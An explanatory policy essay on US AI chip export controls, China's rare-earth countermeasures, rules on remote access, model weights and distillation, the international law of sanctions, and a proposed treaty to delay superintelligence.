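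China was trying to build its own chip industry well before 2018. It set up a large state investment fund for chips in 2014 and published self-sufficiency targets the next year. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers more customers, because private companies that had ignored those targets now had to buy Chinese chips. By 2025 Beijing was discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip even after Washington allowed them, so lifting the controls would probably not restore Nvidia's old position.

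More customers do not solve Huawei's immediate problem, however, which is that it cannot buy an extreme ultraviolet machine at any price. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype, but it had not yet made working chips, and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese machines will be ready before 2030. Until they are, the controls on equipment limit how far Huawei can benefit from the controls on chips. If Chinese toolmakers succeed, the equipment controls will have helped them by making SMIC test and buy machines it would otherwise have ignored.

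A delay also has a different value in AI than in the nuclear case. A state that wants one bomb needs a fixed amount of enriched uranium, and slow centrifuges will eventually produce it. Companies competing in AI need computing power comparable to their rivals', and the rivals' supply keeps growing. A four-year lag can therefore matter for as long as it lasts, but the United States has to keep renewing its controls to maintain that lag.

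### Rare earths in return

China also has a chokepoint in rare earths, a group of 17 metals. It mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90%, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Small amounts of two of these metals, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets working at high temperatures in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In April 2025, days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, carmakers in several countries were running short, and Ford briefly closed a factory in Chicago.

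The United States retaliated in May by restricting sales of chip design software to China, and lifted the restriction in early July after China agreed to speed up rare-earth licences. The American commerce secretary also linked the resumption of H20 sales to the agreement on magnets. American officials were now trading export controls, which they had justified on national security grounds, for Chinese concessions.

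On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China added five more rare earths to its controls and, for the first time, claimed authority over foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips. A German company that made magnets with Chinese dysprosium would have needed Beijing's permission to sell them to an American customer, even if the dysprosium made up only 0.1% of their value.

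After Trump and Xi met at the end of October, both governments suspended their new rules for a year. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China's ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons, is suspended until 27 January 2027, but China still forbids sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The April 2025 licences remain in force.

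This is unusually clear evidence of coercion, because the American concessions came within months and officials publicly linked some of them to rare earths. Trump's wish to avoid a trade war also contributed to the concessions. The United States still kept its main controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools.

Other countries are trying to end their dependence on Chinese rare earths, much as China is trying to do with US-controlled chip technology. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company expects to open a large magnet factory in 2028. Refining rare earths is polluting, and it is unprofitable without such support, but the chemistry is well known, so China's advantage may be easier to erode than ASML's.

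## Controls on rented computing power and AI models

For years, American controls on AI chips depended on where a chip was, so a Chinese company that could not import the chips could rent them abroad instead of smuggling them in. A developer in Hangzhou could log in to a data centre in Malaysia, upload its training data, run 10,000 Nvidia chips for a month and download the finished model. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, that would cost about $18 million.

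Renting was legal because BIS had decided in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network fell outside the export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) by the law firm Wiley. BIS confirmed this position in 2014. Few people were renting supercomputers to train AI at the time. In May 2025 BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train models for weapons or military intelligence, but ordinary commercial training stayed legal.

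TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across South-East Asia, then sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that some of the chips may also have gone to China itself, which was never legal.

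### A limit of about 760 chips

BIS closed much of the gap on 19 November 2026. Its new rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), puts a condition on the supply of chips rather than treating renting as an export. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Iran or Russia. The condition also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries, so Alibaba cannot avoid it by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. BIS will decide applications case by case. Its foreign direct product rule already gives it authority over chips made in Taiwan.

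"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12,000,000. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a rating of 989 × 16 = 15,824. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s. For Nvidia's newer B200, rated at about 36,000, the limit is about 330 chips, which would fit in five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

That is small compared with the largest American data centres, which hold hundreds of thousands of chips, but it is enough to train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, its December 2024 model, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a Chinese-market version of the H100. With 760 chips, the same run would take about five months. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to repeat that run, but not enough to keep up with the leading developers.

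A customer might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of ten data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work among themselves as a single system. The rule would probably not combine ten unconnected sites. Training one model across them would be slow because the chips have to exchange results constantly, although researchers have found methods that need far less communication. Running a finished model across separate sites is easier, since each site can hold its own copy and serve its own users.

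How rented chips are counted also matters to operators. If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from one data centre, together they exceed the limit, though each is far below it. BIS's introduction to the rule sometimes refers to "an entity" and sometimes to "companies". Morrison Foerster advises businesses to comment on both the threshold and how rentals are added up. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

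### Chips already abroad

The rule also covers chips that left the United States or Taiwan long ago. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 5,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local banks, and in 2027 a ByteDance subsidiary asks to rent 1,000 of them. The operator needs an American licence for the change of use, even if it bought the chips second-hand and has never dealt with an American company.

Data centres that were already over the limit before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot switch off a chip in Johor, so its main threat is to stop the operator from buying more. An operator planning to expand would lose a great deal, but one with a full building and a Chinese tenant on a long lease might decide it has enough chips, much as some Chinese refineries decided they could do without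 American banks. AI chips become outdated within a few years, however, so the restrictions would hurt even that operator more over time.

BIS separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because it thinks the risk of diversion is higher there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these are due monthly. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

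### What a data centre would have to know

Under American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely. Officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out, so an operator cannot protect itself by asking no questions.

If a start-up in Jakarta wants to rent 1,000 H100s, the data centre operator first has to find out who owns it. The start-up may belong to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which may belong to investors in Hangzhou. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to look for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, but no list exists of every company with a Chinese parent.

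The operator also has to know who will use the chips, because the rule covers indirect access. The start-up could be entirely Indonesian and still resell the computing time to a developer in Shenzhen. The operator would see only an Indonesian customer paying its bills unless it checked where users logged in from, which they could disguise. BIS had already addressed this problem in January 2026, when its terms for licensing sales of certain chips to China required buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

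Operators may even need to know what the chips are doing, because the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses which videos TikTok shows next. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, also trains general AI models, and both kinds of work can run on the same chips. Most cloud companies promise not to look at customers' data, but they can measure power use and network traffic, which differ between training a large model and serving short videos. A customer that mixes the two would still be hard to classify.

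Even so, renting is easier to police than selling, because the chips stay with the operator. The operator can check each tenant every month and cut off access the day it discovers a false name. The tenant then keeps only the models it has already trained.

### Objections and early effects

Companies complained first about the procedure. One cloud executive told the Financial Times that no one knew how to apply for a licence "while the 90-day clock is ticking", according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). The server makers Dell and Supermicro had told buyers in the four countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. As with Banco Delta Asia, businesses cut off customers before the government had ruled on any case, and honest buyers lost their orders too.

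Financing for new data centres has also become less certain. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, but TechSpot reports that some of the bankers who had agreed to finance the project stopped issuing about $500 million of credit. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reports that Singapore's government said it was studying the rule and seeking "trusted access" for local companies. Garekar warns that the rule could end the region's data centre boom.

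Another objection is that renting was good for the United States. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that Chinese companies that use American chips come to depend on American technology. A rental customer is more dependent than a buyer, since the supplier can end the service. But the US government had no legal means of ending the service until November, and the customer kept any models it had trained. In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as closing "dangerous export control loopholes".

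Disagreement within the administration may weaken enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this to mean that the Commerce Department had resisted "to the bitter end". If McGuire is right, the department that must now review the licence applications opposed the rule.

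China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), and China could do so with its rare-earth controls. The best early indication of delay comes from unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They said the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. This is the company's worst-case forecast, and a developer has reasons both to exaggerate the harm and to play it down.

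### The control on model weights

A finished model is much harder to control than the chips that trained it. The model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run it.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control the export of model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. It applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which would take 760 H100s more than ten years at 40% of full speed. The control also affected cloud companies, because a foreign customer could train such a model in an American data centre and then send the weights home. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls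 on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised cloud companies to ask customers about such plans, because the companies might otherwise share responsibility for an illegal export.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. The Trump administration announced that month that it would drop the whole framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the control on weights. BIS never enforced the control, so there is no record of how it would have worked.

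Export controls on model weights face problems that the Nuclear Suppliers Group does not. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the theft may be harder to notice than that of a centrifuge. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent abroad in a little over two hours on an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways of stealing weights, ranging from bribing employees to breaking into the building. An export licence requirement does not stop any of them, though better security, which the developer has to pay for, might.

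Trusted recipients can also pass weights on. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody posted them online for anyone to download.

Many developers publish their models' weights. The 2025 control did not apply to published weights, and American export law generally does not restrict published information. This limits what a control could achieve, because a foreign buyer refused a closed model can download the best open one. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all publish models, so Chinese developers already have strong weights without importing any. A control could deny them only the lead that the best closed models have over open ones at any moment.

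Anyone who obtains a model's weights still needs chips to run them. The terabyte model would fit in the memory of about 13 H100s, which would take two standard eight-chip servers. A data centre could rent out 47 such pairs without reaching the November rule's limit. Chip controls can therefore restrict how many people use a stolen model, but they can hardly stop a government that wants to run a few copies for hacking or weapons research.

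### Distillation

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. DeepSeek demonstrated this openly with its own R1 model in January 2025. It used R1 to produce most of about 800,000 examples, and smaller models trained on them became much better at mathematics. Buying 800,000 examples from a leading model would cost about $60,000, assuming 5,000 tokens (word fragments) per example and a price of $15 per million tokens.

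On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, had reported in February that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Those figures don't measure how much the exchanges improved the developers' models.

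Chinese officials defended distillation in talks that July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They are right that it is standard. American companies distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, and no law forbids the practice in general. The American complaint is that Chinese companies distilled American models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and the opening of thousands of accounts under false names suggests that the customers knew this.

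The companies can enforce that rule mainly by closing accounts, which is quick but easy to get around. A blocked customer can buy access through a reseller, much as Karl Lee used new front companies to collect money. Developers can also check identities, limit how many questions an account may ask, and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models. All of these measures make the product worse for honest customers.

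Lawsuits look weaker. An American company could sue for breach of contract, but it would have to prove who controlled the accounts and then collect damages in China. Copyright probably does not protect text that a model generates without a human author. Trade secret law fits stolen model weights better than answers that the company sells to the public.

The government's export controls do not fit the problem well either. Wiley points out that BIS has not traditionally treated foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export if they cannot download it. Putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List would therefore not, by itself, bar an American company from answering the developer's queries. A Treasury designation would, but it would also be far more disruptive. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and designating the company would hurt American investors and merchants around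 the world. Under any sanction, investigators would still have to find the resellers.

Sources disagree about how much a successful crackdown would slow China. One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation helps most when there is a better model to imitate, so it can bring a developer close to the leader but is a poor way to get ahead. The developer also needs chips to train on the better model's answers. Washington is trying to stop Chinese companies from both distilling and renting chips, which makes it harder to tell which account is right.

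## Are these measures lawful?

A government that acts without a Security Council resolution may need another legal basis. A simple refusal to trade usually needs none. The law is much less settled when a government breaks a treaty with the country it wants to pressure, or punishes foreign companies for what they do abroad. Sabotage such as the Stuxnet attack was probably illegal.

### The freedom to stop trading

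The International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities* remains the main ruling on economic pressure. Nicaragua brought the case against the United States, which was trying to weaken Nicaragua's left-wing government in the 1980s. The United States armed rebels and mined Nicaraguan ports. It also ended economic aid, cut its import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90%, and imposed a general trade embargo on 1 May 1985. The court rejected Nicaragua's argument that the economic measures amounted to illegal intervention in its affairs. It held that a state "is not bound to continue particular trade relations longer than it sees ..." unless a treaty or another legal duty requires it to.

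Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion. A state can take such a step without showing that the target broke any rule. One example is a Nuclear Suppliers Group member's refusal to sell maraging steel to Iran. NPT members promise each other "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, but the treaty does not specify who must sell what to whom, so a buyer who is refused would find it hard to prove a breach.

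The United States still lost on the embargo because of a 1956 treaty in which it had promised Nicaragua freedom of commerce and navigation. Either side could end the treaty with a year's notice, but Washington gave notice on the day it imposed the embargo. The International Court of Justice found a breach by twelve votes to three. The treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, but the judges held that the United States could not decide alone what was necessary. They saw no evidence that Nicaragua had become a threat in May 1985, since Washington had been criticising the same policies for four years.

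Nicaragua gained little from winning. The Security Council can enforce the Court's judgments, but in October 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

### Iran's cases against the United States

Iran had a similar treaty with the United States, signed in 1955 and still in force decades after the two countries broke off relations. In July 2018 Iran asked the Court to rule that the United States was violating the treaty by restoring sanctions after leaving the nuclear deal. That October the judges unanimously issued an interim order requiring the United States to remove obstacles to exports of food, medicine and parts needed for the safety of civil aircraft. Washington announced the same day that it was ending the treaty, which required a year's notice. The treaty therefore expired in October 2019 and cannot have forbidden sanctions that the United States added in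 2026. In February 2021 the Court decided that it could hear the case, but it had still not ruled on the main claims seven years after Iran filed the case.

An older case, from 2016, concerned Iranian property that American courts had used to compensate victims of attacks blamed on Iran. In March 2023 the Court found that the United States had violated the rights of several Iranian companies. It rejected Iran's largest claim, over about $1.75 billion belonging to the central bank, because the treaty protected companies and the judges did not consider the bank a company. The two governments had until March 2025 to agree on compensation, after which either could ask the Court to set the amount.

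### Breaking a promise in response to a breach

A state may sometimes suspend a duty it owes to its target. In 1978 the United States accused France of breaking their aviation agreement by stopping Pan Am from moving Paris-bound passengers to a smaller plane in London. The United States then moved to suspend some of Air France's flights to Los Angeles, which the agreement also protected. Arbitrators found that this response was not clearly disproportionate.

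Lawyers call such a response a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act that the law permits because another state broke its obligations first. The rules are usually taken from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as evidence of customary law, which grows out of what states do in the belief that the law allows or requires it. Under article 22, a countermeasure is not wrongful if it meets the conditions in articles 49 to 54. According to *Countermeasures*, the commission's commentary on these articles, a state that acts on its own view of a breach does so at its own risk, because if it is mistaken, it has broken the law itself.

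The EU's 2012 sanctions on Iran show how hard the conditions are to apply. Pierre-Emmanuel Dupont, a French lawyer, argued in Arms Control Law's *France’s ‘responsibility’ to strenghten sanctions against Iran* (2012) that any further sanctions would "necessarily" be countermeasures. His claim seems too broad for the oil embargo. The EU had no general trade agreement with Iran, and Iran does not belong to the World Trade Organization, so under the Nicaragua ruling European countries could probably stop buying its oil lawfully. Dupont's argument fits the freeze on the central bank's assets better, because a state's property normally has immunity abroad. Some lawyers think this immunity protects only against courts, not ministers' orders. Iran has raised a related question in a case it brought against Canada in 2023.

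If the EU's measures did need justifying, they met some conditions more clearly than others:

| Condition | EU sanctions of 2012 |
|---|---|
| The target has broken an obligation (article 49) | Iran had ignored binding Council resolutions; lawyers disagreed about its other alleged breaches |
| The aim is compliance, not punishment (49) | The EU wanted Iran to stop enrichment, as the Council had demanded |
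| The effects are reversible as far as possible (49) | The EU eased some sanctions in 2014 and lifted most in 2016 |
| No force, and no violation of fundamental human rights (50) | No force, but medicine became harder to import |
| The response is proportionate to the injury (51) | Hard to judge, because no EU country had suffered a measurable injury |
| The state demands compliance, gives notice and offers to negotiate (52) | The EU had been calling for compliance and taking part in talks for years |
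| The measures end once the target complies (53) | Never fully tested, since the 2015 deal let Iran continue enrichment |

In *Iran's (Non-)Compliance with its Non-Proliferation Obligations Revisited* (DIPublico), Dupont also disputed the IAEA board's 2005 finding of non-compliance. Iran's safeguards agreement is meant to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors had found unreported material and activities but no proof of diversion, so Dupont thought the board had misread the agreement. The agency was also a party to the agreement, and Dupont argued that only an international court or tribunal could rule authoritatively on a breach.

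N. J. Calamita takes almost the opposite view, that the case for countermeasures is strongest when the body that monitors an agreement has found a violation. The commission's commentary partly supports Calamita, because it requires a real breach but not a prior court ruling. A rule that made states wait for a court would also protect any state that refused to appear before one. In any case, Iran's defiance of the Council's orders to stop enrichment is easier to establish than diversion.

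### Who may respond?

A harder problem for the EU was that Iran had not injured any European country in particular. Article 48 lets states that are not directly injured demand an end to certain breaches, including breaches of duties owed to the whole international community, but it does not settle whether they may also take countermeasures.

The commission tried to settle this in 2000 with a draft article that allowed such countermeasures against serious breaches. Spain and Costa Rica supported the idea, but China, Japan and Mexico wanted the article removed. Tanzania's delegate called all countermeasures a threat to small and weak states. Britain suggested leaving the question open, and article 54 now does so. It preserves the right of other states to take "lawful measures" but does not specify which measures are lawful.

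States had taken such measures before. In 1982 the European Community, Australia, Canada and New Zealand banned Argentine imports after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, although trade agreements protected some of those imports. In 1998 Britain planned to ban Yugoslav flights because of the Kosovo crisis, after giving the year's notice that the two countries' aviation treaty required. It then banned them immediately, saying that President Slobodan Milošević had "forfeited the right" to insist on notice. Britain called its grounds "moral and political", which is weak evidence that it believed it had a legal right. The commission found such practice too rare, and limited to too few countries, to establish a rule.

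The Nicaragua judgment also points against a general right to take countermeasures. The judges said that even if Nicaragua had armed rebels in El Salvador, only El Salvador and other victims could have taken countermeasures, not the United States. But the judges were mainly concerned with the use of force and with wrongs done to particular neighbours rather than to all states.

Article 42 may provide a way around article 54. Under article 42, a breach injures every party to an agreement if it radically changes the position of them all. Disarmament treaties are the standard example, because each country gives up a weapon on the understanding that the others will too. Secretly building a bomb would be a breach of this kind. It is less clear that Iran's failure to report uranium radically changed the position of every other party, including distant ones such as Portugal.

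Mirko Sossai also asks whether states may still take countermeasures once the Security Council has imposed its own sanctions. China and Russia had kept energy sanctions out of Resolution 1929, and they could argue that the Council had decided how much pressure was appropriate. But the resolution did not forbid states to go further. *Extraterritorial sanctions in response to global security challenges* (Franchini, 2023) discusses countermeasures as "gap fillers" in the UN system. The EU's oil embargo was therefore probably lawful without any justification, while the lawfulness of its freeze on the central bank depended on legal questions that remain unsettled.

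### Regulating foreigners abroad

European ministers were at least regulating European companies. American secondary sanctions and chip controls affect people who may never have set foot in the United States. Under customary law a state needs a "genuine connection" with whatever it regulates. The American law professor William Dodge, Dodge (2023), in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, lists six traditional grounds:

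| Ground | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Conduct inside the country | A California factory exporting chips |
| Effects | Conduct abroad with substantial effects at home | Foreign firms fixing prices for goods sold there |
| Nationality | The country's own people and companies, anywhere | An American engineer in a Chinese chip factory |
| Nationality of the victim | Serious crimes against its citizens abroad | A terrorist attack on tourists |
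| Protective principle | Threats to its security or basic functions | Counterfeiting its currency abroad |
| Universal jurisdiction | A few crimes that concern every state | Piracy |

According to Ruys and Ryngaert's *Secondary Sanctions* (2020), most secondary sanctions pass this test because they keep foreigners out of American markets. If the Treasury orders American banks to close an Egyptian bank's correspondent accounts, it is regulating American banks in the United States. The Egyptian bank had no right to those accounts, even though it may lose a lot of money without them.

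Fines and criminal charges need a stronger connection because they punish conduct rather than withdraw a privilege. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay $8.9 billion, largely for moving sanctioned countries' dollars through New York. Ruys and Ryngaert think that connection is too weak, because foreign companies often have to use dollars to trade oil. Dodge agrees, and applies the same reasoning to the American charges against Halkbank, a Turkish state bank accused of helping Iran obtain more than $20 billion of its oil and gas revenue. Dodge thinks clearing a payment between two foreigners has no substantial effect on the American financial system.

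The connection to the United States looks stronger when a bank deceives its American partners. BNP Paribas removed or obscured the names of sanctioned parties in payment records, so banks in New York processed transfers they would otherwise have stopped. The connection was weaker in Meng Wanzhou's case, as Dodge told the Canadian court considering her extradition, because a Chinese executive had allegedly deceived a British bank in Hong Kong. A Brooklyn jury's verdict against Huawei does not resolve this objection, because jurors apply American law.

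Most of the October 2022 chip controls also rest on familiar grounds for jurisdiction. Territory covers the limits on exports from the United States, and nationality covers the limits on American engineers. The foreign direct product rule does not fit easily under any of the six grounds. When TSMC ships a chip from Taiwan to Shanghai, the connection to the United States is the American technology in its factory. Dodge doubts that this connection is enough, and Ruys and Ryngaert had reached a similar conclusion about older controls on foreigners re-exporting American goods.

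Some lawyers answer that the protective principle permits the rule. This is plausible for chips that could train military AI, but not for everything the rule covers. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei that it could have sold to most other buyers without a licence. The drives came under American rules because of the equipment used to make them.

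Other governments' reactions matter because they help form customary law. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Its allies protested that this was illegal, and it backed down. Dodge notes that Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan made no such protest about the 2022 chip rules. Their silence does not prove that they agree, since they depend on American technology and protection. China did protest, but it claimed similar authority over foreign goods in its own 2025 rare-earth rule, now suspended, and will therefore find it harder to call the American theory illegal.

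Europe's position has also shifted. In 2019 the EU and its member states considered American secondary sanctions on Iran contrary to international law, according to FEPS (2019), a Brussels think tank. In August 2026 the EU welcomed an American campaign that relied on them.

The November 2026 rule on rented computing power extends American claims of jurisdiction to chips already abroad, but its main penalty is a refusal to supply more chips. When the suppliers are American companies, this is close to an ordinary refusal to trade, so the rule's enforcement may be easier to defend than its claim of jurisdiction. For criminal cases, the Belfer Center recommended updating the treaties under which police forces help one another, so that American officials could act alone less often.

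### The security exception in trade law

In the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), WTO members have promised not to ban most imports from or exports to one another. Iran and North Korea are not members, so these rules matter mainly for measures that affect other countries, such as China. Article XXI of the GATT contains security exceptions. One allows action under the UN Charter to maintain peace, which protects a state carrying out Council sanctions. Another lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests if the action concerns nuclear materials, arms or supplies for a military establishment, or if it is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

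The word "considers" gives governments more freedom than the 1956 treaty with Nicaragua did, as the judges in the Nicaragua case pointed out. The United States has long maintained that article XXI leaves the whole question to the government invoking it. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russia to Central Asia. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed, and that Russia had to invoke its security interests in good faith. Russia still won, because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency and the restrictions were plausibly connected to it.

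In December 2022, another panel ruled against the United States, finding that no such emergency justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. Washington rejected the ruling and appealed. Since it had blocked the appointment of appeal judges for years, nobody could hear the appeal, and the ruling never became binding.

That same month China filed a complaint against the October 2022 chip controls. The United States agreed to talks but replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security. China had still not asked for a panel nearly three years later. It had little reason to hurry, since Washington could have appealed a defeat in the same way.

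If a panel did hear the case, the United States could reasonably defend controls on the most powerful chips by arguing that such chips supply China's armed forces "directly or indirectly". The good-faith requirement might be harder to meet, because American officials have tied some chip sales to rare-earth supplies or a share of the revenue. A government can change its mind about a security risk, but a panel might ask why rare earths or revenue made the risk acceptable.

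### Was Stuxnet a use of force?

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. In 2009, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn invited independent experts to work out how such rules apply to computer attacks. The resulting *Tallinn Manual* (2013), which is neither a treaty nor NATO policy, treats a computer attack as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack that qualifies as one. By that test, breaking centrifuges with software is a use of force if breaking them with explosives would be.

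The experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was also an "armed attack", the more serious category that would have entitled Iran to defend itself with force. Some thought the damage was severe enough to qualify. If it was not an armed attack, Iran could respond only by peaceful means, such as countermeasures.

The United States and Israel, if they were responsible, would have had few good defences. A claim of self-defence would have needed an imminent attack, and Iran had no bomb. Countermeasures must not involve force. The damage may have been too small to count as force, since the number of broken machines is uncertain, but the sabotage would still fit the other conditions for countermeasures poorly, because its makers gave no notice and the damage to the rotors could not be reversed. Israel would have had a further difficulty because it has never joined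 the NPT, so Iran owed it no duties under that treaty.

Iran blamed its enemies for the virus but did not formally claim to have suffered an armed attack. It may have preferred not to set a standard by which others could judge its own hackers. Other governments said little about the law, so the experts' opinion remains largely untested.

### Votes at the United Nations

Many governments object to autonomous sanctions, even those that amount only to retorsion. The UN General Assembly regularly condemns "unilateral coercive measures" as contrary to international law and human rights, usually with more than 110 votes in favour and around 50 against. Most developing countries vote in favour, along with China and Russia, while the United States and nearly all of Europe vote against.

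Such resolutions are not binding, but they show that most states reject a broad right to use economic pressure. An American delegate replied in 2021 that every state has a sovereign right to choose its economic relations, and that sanctions are a legitimate response to violations of international norms. The Nicaragua judgment supports the first claim, but it does not establish a right to fine foreigners or break treaties. Some supporters of the resolutions use economic pressure themselves, as China did with rare earths in 2025.

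### The humanitarian objection

Under article 50, a countermeasure may not violate fundamental human rights. American and European sanctions on Iran exempt most food and medicine, so governments usually say the sanctions meet this standard. But banks and suppliers often refuse exempt business. Human Rights Watch's *Maximum Pressure* (2019) described Iranian children with epidermolysis bullosa, a disease that makes the skin blister and tear. A European maker of the special dressings they needed had stopped doing business with Iran because of American sanctions, although medical goods were exempt.

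Iran's government was partly to blame for some shortages. In December 2012 President Ahmadinejad dismissed the health minister, Marzieh Vahid Dastjerdi, who had complained that the government was not releasing the foreign currency set aside for importing medicine. But sanctions had already made foreign currency scarce.

*Effects of International Sanctions on Age-Specific Mortality* (Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot, *The Lancet Global Health*, 2025) compared death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. It estimated that unilateral sanctions caused about 564,000 deaths a year worldwide, with a range of 368,000 to 761,000. Young children accounted for a large share of these deaths. The study found no clear effect for UN sanctions.

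Governments tend to impose sanctions on countries already suffering from war, repression or economic mismanagement, which also kill people. The three economists used several statistical methods to separate the causes, but no method can do so completely for countries as different as Iran, Syria and Venezuela. Their estimate is stronger evidence that broad economic sanctions kill many people than of the exact number. It provides little evidence about narrower controls. Cutting off a country's banks can stop a hospital from paying for medicine, but refusing to sell a centrifuge rotor or an AI chip does not.

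## Proposals for enforcing an AI agreement

No international agreement limits how powerful an AI system a country may build. Several writers have proposed one, borrowing many of their enforcement methods from nuclear nonproliferation. Most want to prevent or delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. They disagree about whether the leading AI powers would enforce limits together or hold each other back by threats.

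### A council of two

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They fear that nobody could control a superintelligence, and want to postpone its creation, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, taking the place that the Security Council has in nuclear matters. At first its only members would be the United States and China. It would act by consensus, and either member could veto decisions by a technical body that keeps records, coordinates monitoring and adjusts the limits. Other countries could join the agreement without getting a seat on the council. The main limits are:

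| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together or connected | Only at declared, monitored sites |

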